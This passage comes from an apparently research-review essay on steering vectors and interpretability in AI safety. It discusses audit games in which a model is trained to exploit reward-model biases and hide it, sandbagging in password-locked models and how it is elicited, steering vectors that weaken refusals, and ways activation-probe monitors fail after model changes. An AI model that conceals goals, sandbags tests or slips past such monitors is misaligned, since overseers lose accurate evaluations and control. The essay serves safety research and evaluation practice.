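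In the same way, plex argues, interpretability researchers may believe they are doing pure safety work while AI companies use their results to find inefficiencies in models. Commercial incentives steer idealistic people towards safety research that is also profitable, and high salaries and prestige make this look like success. plex advises researchers to ask "Who will cite my work?" instead of looking for a story in which the work does good.

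One commenter on the post replied much as Chan had in 2023, that interpretability hadn't yet made a major difference to capabilities. The commenter thought people like the field because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most work on aligning superintelligence does not. plex accepted that this was a large part of the explanation. Another commenter suggested that interpretability attracts young researchers because it trains them for well-paid jobs in machine learning. If that is right, the field could lose talent to capabilities work even if its findings never improved a model's performance.

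The history also complicates the analogy. According to another reply, less than half of the Apollo budget paid for launch vehicles, and NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. If so, the peaceful programme benefited from technology the armed forces had already paid for, which is close to the argument that commercial money will help safety. The analogy doesn't show which way the benefits will mostly flow in AI, but it does give a good reason to watch where people and methods go after a project ends. There is more to watch now than in 2024, since Goodfire sells interpretability as a way to build models.

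*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, describes how a field can drift even without commercial pressure. It uses two hypothetical scoreboards, one for understanding models and one for improving some chosen measure. Studying internals takes more effort than prompting, but under the pragmatic approach it has to beat prompting on the chosen measure to continue. Researchers then drop projects that explain something without improving that measure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers a partial answer, because it allows the measure to be a falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation. Researchers can then measure understanding itself, which a leaderboard of maths results wouldn't let them do.

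### Steering is a poor guide to detection

Steering a model to reason better and detecting when it is deceiving people are less closely related abilities than they seem, so success at the first may give a team false confidence in the second. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a finding by Arad and colleagues that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output. Recognising a behaviour after it happens also seems to differ from predicting it. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), a classifier trained on a model's finished answers was much worse at predicting what the model was about to do than one trained on activations from the whole response. Recognising deceit in a completed answer may therefore be little help in spotting a plan to deceive.

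Steering can still help with detection indirectly, as it did when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. But the evidence for a safety benefit was the misbehaviour that the researchers then observed, which they could not have predicted from any improvement in maths.

### What an audit has to show

In a benchmark experiment, the researchers know the task and the right answers, and they can keep trying vectors until one works. An auditor looking for hidden aims in a model doesn't know what the fault is, or whether there is one, and the model may be hiding it. Researchers test a method for this kind of audit by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator who hasn't been told about it can use the method to find it.

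Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for such a test. Part of its training text described a made-up Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One of these biases was favoring recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and not to disclose this. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to Haiku and won if it showed that Haiku *knew* it was exploiting documented biases, rather than just that Haiku added chocolate to recipes.

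Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found references to known reward model biases. The text used to train the NLA didn't include the planted documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already held some information about them.

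This is direct but still modest evidence of safety value. The percentages describe repeated attempts on one model, not the share of misaligned models that an auditor would catch. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one win 72% to 80% of the time, but the auditor would still need to work out which of the ten reports to believe. NLAs at a later layer didn't reveal the motive. The team had also extended an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, a reasonable change that probably favours the NLA. When the auditor could search the original training text, which contained the planted documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

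Sheshadri and colleagues used a wider range of targets, 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess. The investigator had ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, and the investigator read the results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools barely helped on models that had learned from example conversations, and tools that helped on easy targets often hurt performance on harder ones. The study didn't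 test NLAs, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but it shows how much an audit can achieve with good prompts.

The most serious challenge comes from tests on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd things that models do with ordinary prompts and tested the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the team renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The team then gave another AI the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoder features, an NLA or a related tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and still held after Claude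 Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

Two of the four researchers had helped lead the NLA project, so this is not a hostile test. The team found that the NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases where the edit made a difference. The experiment is hard on these tools in one respect. The conversation already reveals a lot, so they have little to add, whereas an audit for hidden motives looks for things the conversation leaves out. Still, success with planted behaviours doesn't guarantee success with natural ones.

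In at least one case, an NLA led to a discovery about a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before Claude wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. They chose this case to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works, but the NLA's descriptions did lead them to look for faulty data that they could then check for themselves.

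## What safety researchers should measure and report

Anthropic's audit game tests whether a method can find a hidden motive, but not whether the same method makes models more capable, weakens their refusals or interferes with their monitors. Researchers can check for all three effects with existing tests, but most experiments on reasoning vectors reported only benchmark scores.

### Measuring safety and capability together

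A method can raise a safety score by making a model safer, or just by making it more capable. More capable models make fewer careless mistakes, but they can do more damage if someone misuses them or loses control of them. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) therefore ask safety researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on a standard test. The method should improve the balance between safety and general ability, and a cautious researcher would look for one that leaves general ability roughly unchanged. For instance, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, more honest or better at judging its own certainty. Accuracy is a capability, so they recommend working on the other two.

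When interpretability researchers test an explanation by changing a model's performance, they should measure any capability gain. Some safety researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities anyway. Their reply is less convincing for interpretability, because changing a model's performance is sometimes the best test of an explanation.

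Hendrycks and others later checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named the study after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, put the tests on a common scale, and computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

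ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
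| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user's views | −67% |

A higher score always means safer behaviour, so the last row shows that more capable models were *more* sycophantic. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several safety benchmarks were at least as strongly correlated with general ability as a typical capability test. GPQA's creators hoped it would help people study how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Zhang and colleagues used part of it to show that their steering vectors improved reasoning.

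Ren and colleagues count any correlation with ability below 40% as low, including −67%, but a benchmark with a strongly negative correlation isn't independent of ability. If sycophancy grows with ability, a method that only damages a model might appear to make it safer. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A problem can also be important even if its benchmark correlates highly with ability.

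A more basic limitation is that a correlation across models doesn't show how a method affects a single model. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may still isolate changes in calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model. A test of a steering vector is such a comparison, so the best evidence comes from running the same model with and without the vector.

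Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and it changed the ranking of methods. Some steering methods beat prompting on an older benchmark's combined score, which covers only the target concept, relevance and fluency, but they no longer did once the team counted the other side effects. The tests took considerable resources, and the team ran the most demanding ones on only 50 of the 500 concepts. They also counted TruthfulQA as a test of reliability, although across models it mostly tracks general ability. Studies of steering already use joint measurement, but papers that promote a reasoning vector seldom include the safety measurements.

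### A two-column report for one vector

Suppose a team builds a vector to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, then tests the vector on 500 maths problems and 500 conversations in which the user gets something wrong. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Maths problems solved | Users' mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Random vector of equal length | 59.4% | 50.6% |
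| Best prompt | 60.4% | 57.0% |
| Vector at strength 1 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Vector at strength 2 | 65.0% | 62.0% |

If results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5 between versions, each change has a standard error of about 2.2 points. At strength 1, the vector raises the rate of corrected mistakes by 10 points and leaves the maths score about the same. Doubling the strength adds only 2 points to the safety score but almost 5 to the maths score, so most of the extra effect is a capability gain. The team should recommend strength 1 and report that it beats a good prompt by only 3 points.

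Reporting both changes with their standard errors is better than dividing one by the other to get a "safety-capabilities ratio" (Hendrycks and Mazeika's term), which would be misleading here. The ratio at strength 1 is 10 / 0.2 = 50, but it would be about 4 if the true effect on maths were one standard error higher.

A safety researcher who never sees the maths column may spread a capability method without knowing it. Including the column could draw attention to the vector from people who want more capable models, but they can easily run a maths benchmark themselves. This concern is stronger when the gain is large, and the team then has to decide who should see the report at all.

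### Allowing for cheap improvements in dangerous-capability tests

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and choose safeguards partly by the results. If a small vector or a better prompt can raise a score, the unmodified model's score may understate the danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation in these tests as finding the score a model could reach after whatever enhancements a motivated bad actor would make. These include fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation at test time. The paper cites a case in which tools, written reasoning and other techniques improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

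Evaluators have disagreed about whether steering belongs on this list. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with deliberately hidden abilities. It concluded that steering fails and recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) challenged this result. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The paper's main test models were "password-locked", meaning they were trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password.

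Ordinary steering pushes an activation h by a fixed amount along a direction. Le and colleagues instead set its position on that direction to a chosen value t:

h′ = h − (hᵀv)v + t·v

The unit vector v comes from the difference between the model's mean activations when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, and t is the activation's usual position along v when the model answers honestly. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the position was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the team had moved the activation about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to 0 covers 29% of the distance and recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy, so a push that is too weak can make steering seem ineffective.

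Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy lost to sandbagging, about as much as fine-tuning. Random directions and added noise failed. The method also recovered 99% and 94% on two locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a locked Gemma model.

These results come mostly from easy multiple-choice questions. The method also needs a few examples of the same model answering honestly, which an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may not have. The vector depends on what caused the sandbagging, and one built from a model prompted to fail didn't restore the performance of a model fine-tuned to underperform. The method also failed on models with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's activations each time it runs.

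Evaluators should try several methods of eliciting an ability and report the highest score. Fine-tuning is closest to what someone with the model's weights would do, but it can teach the model new material. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, and that direction can't hold the answers to individual questions, so a gain from steering is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

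Companies already do some of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, signatories of the EU's AI Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The elicitation should match what people who might misuse the model could do, and limit the chance that the model deceives its testers. The examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, tools, prompts and more computation, but not steering. Reported practices include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in some tests on weapons.

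Formal allowances for methods that don't exist yet are harder to find. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead relies on Risk Reports every three to six months, which must include evidence about each model's capabilities and the company's reasoning about the risk. The required contents don't include a margin for later enhancement.

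A developer could estimate how much future methods will improve a new model by retesting old models with new methods. Suppose it adds safeguards when a model can do 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A new model does 35% without modification, 40% with the best prompt and 44% after fine-tuning. If similar models gained another 8 points from methods that appeared in the year after their release, the developer should plan for 52% and add the safeguards now.

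No reasonable margin can make up for a badly run test. Astra's edit made the looping Qwen model look far better at maths, but turning off thinking mode would have revealed most of that ability. Evaluators should first try the obvious settings and count the answers that ran out of tokens, then add a margin for what they can't yet test.

The size of the margin should depend partly on who has access to the model. Anyone can modify an open model for years after its release, whereas a company can retest a closed model whenever a new method appears, unless someone steals the weights. DeepMind notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, and says how much elicitation is enough remains an open question. A very large margin would class almost every model as dangerous, and developers would stop taking the threshold seriously.

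### Refusals after a harmless change

Safety test results describe the model that the testers ran. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) showed how much a harmless-looking vector can change those results. They built one vector to make models more willing to answer ordinary requests and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. They then sent 400 harmful requests, undisguised and worded exactly as in a standard benchmark.

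| Model | Vector | Intended effect | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | More compliant | Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 0% | 2% | 38.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | JSON format | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | 0% | 11.5% |

The compliance vector barely increased compliance with harmless requests, because the model already refused only 2% of them. The JSON result is more surprising because the JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply, where the model would normally begin a refusal.

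The last-layer reasoning vector that Sinii and colleagues trained worked mainly by making a maths answer start with "To". Nobody in these studies tested whether such a vector also makes a model less likely to start with a refusal such as "Sorry", but the test would be simple. A vector's effect on safety won't always be large. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a range of vectors usually changed the rate of harmful answers to plain requests by less than 15 percentage points.

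Training can do similar damage even when its purpose is unrelated to harmful requests. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect when someone was steering it. Without any steering, the model's compliance with 100 harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even though the training data included ordinary instructions meant to preserve its behaviour.

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever its direction, layer or strength changes. A fixed vector needs one extra run of each test, but a developer who adjusts the strength for every user would have to test a range of strengths. In a preliminary trial, mixing harmful prompts into the data used to build the vector reduced the damage, but the vector still needs to be tested.

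Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), already recognise that they should evaluate a model throughout its lifecycle and keep checking whether safeguards work. Researchers make the more specific proposal of repeating the tests for each steering vector.

### Monitors on a modified model

A monitor can fail even if the model's refusals don't change. A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and raises an alarm if the result reaches a threshold. If a developer adds the vector v with strength a at the layer the probe reads, the probe's score becomes

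w·(h + a·v) + b = (w·h + b) + a(w·v)

Steering shifts every score by the same amount, a(w·v), but the threshold stays fixed. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the probe flags 1% of them. If steering raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the probe flags 15% of them. If steering lowers every score by the same amount, the probe flags almost no harmless prompts, but it also misses many harmful ones it would have caught. If harmful prompts score 4 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, with the same spread, detection falls from 95% to 64%.

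The AUC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, would not reflect either change. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount. If the probe reads a later layer, the shift may vary between prompts, and the AUC can also change.

Ordinary model updates cause both kinds of failure. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals on two models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, cut the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did so in 43%, and combining adapters with quantisation in 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile and those for refusals the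 least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with losses of about 0.08 to 0.10 after small fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter model and no comparable drop from quantisation alone.

An unchanged AUC isn't enough, however, because the false-alarm rate can still rise. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across their 18 main comparisons, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria. In seven of those comparisons, though, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two of its old value.

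To repair probes that failed after a model update, Duan mapped the updated model's activations back towards the original ones, which needs no new labels. All 111 failed probes that qualified for the test met the criterion for success, but that criterion required only recovering half of the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70, which is a low standard for a safety monitor. A similar repair by Shire and Kim preserved the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate well off target. In the comparisons where they tested it, choosing a new threshold from the scores of stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

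That check takes little compute and should be routine after any change to the model. It can't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, so developers also need to keep a labelled set of harmful prompts. None of these studies used a steering vector as the update, but by the formula above, one would probably shift the probe's scores unless v is at right angles to w. Reading the probe at a layer before the steered one avoids this direct shift, but the probe then can't detect what the steering changes in later layers.

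### Choosing the readers before the result

A team that discovers a large capability gain has strong reasons to publish it and little time to think. It can also redescribe the gain as the purpose of the project, which is harder if it decided beforehand who would see such a result. Hobbhahn and Chan propose a graded set of audiences, and the team could specify in a short written plan when each applies.

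For example, the plan might cover any vector that adds more than 5 points on two unseen reasoning tests in a large current model, while its safety effect stays within the margin of error. Two named people outside the project would read the result first and decide within 30 days whether to publish it, share it with selected researchers or hold it back. If they didn't reply in time, the team would publish the result.

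Researchers in this field can make and keep such commitments about their predictions. Shire and Kim kept a registry of 137 entries, 107 of which stated a prediction, and reported all of them, including those that failed. None of these studies kept a similar registry of decisions about readers, so registering those decisions is only a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it would change what people publish.

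The closest company precedent for handling withheld research findings is Anthropic's policy on risk assessments. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and to disclose where it has redacted the public version. If a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and comment on it publicly. A similar rule for research would let an outsider check whether a withheld result exists and whether the reasons for withholding it are sound.

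Small groups would find this difficult, because they may not know two suitable readers, and a student can lose the credit for a discovery during a month's delay. A numerical trigger will also miss some important results, such as a small gain from a method that an AI system could apply to every new model. The plan should therefore let anyone on the team ask for a review, whatever the scores.
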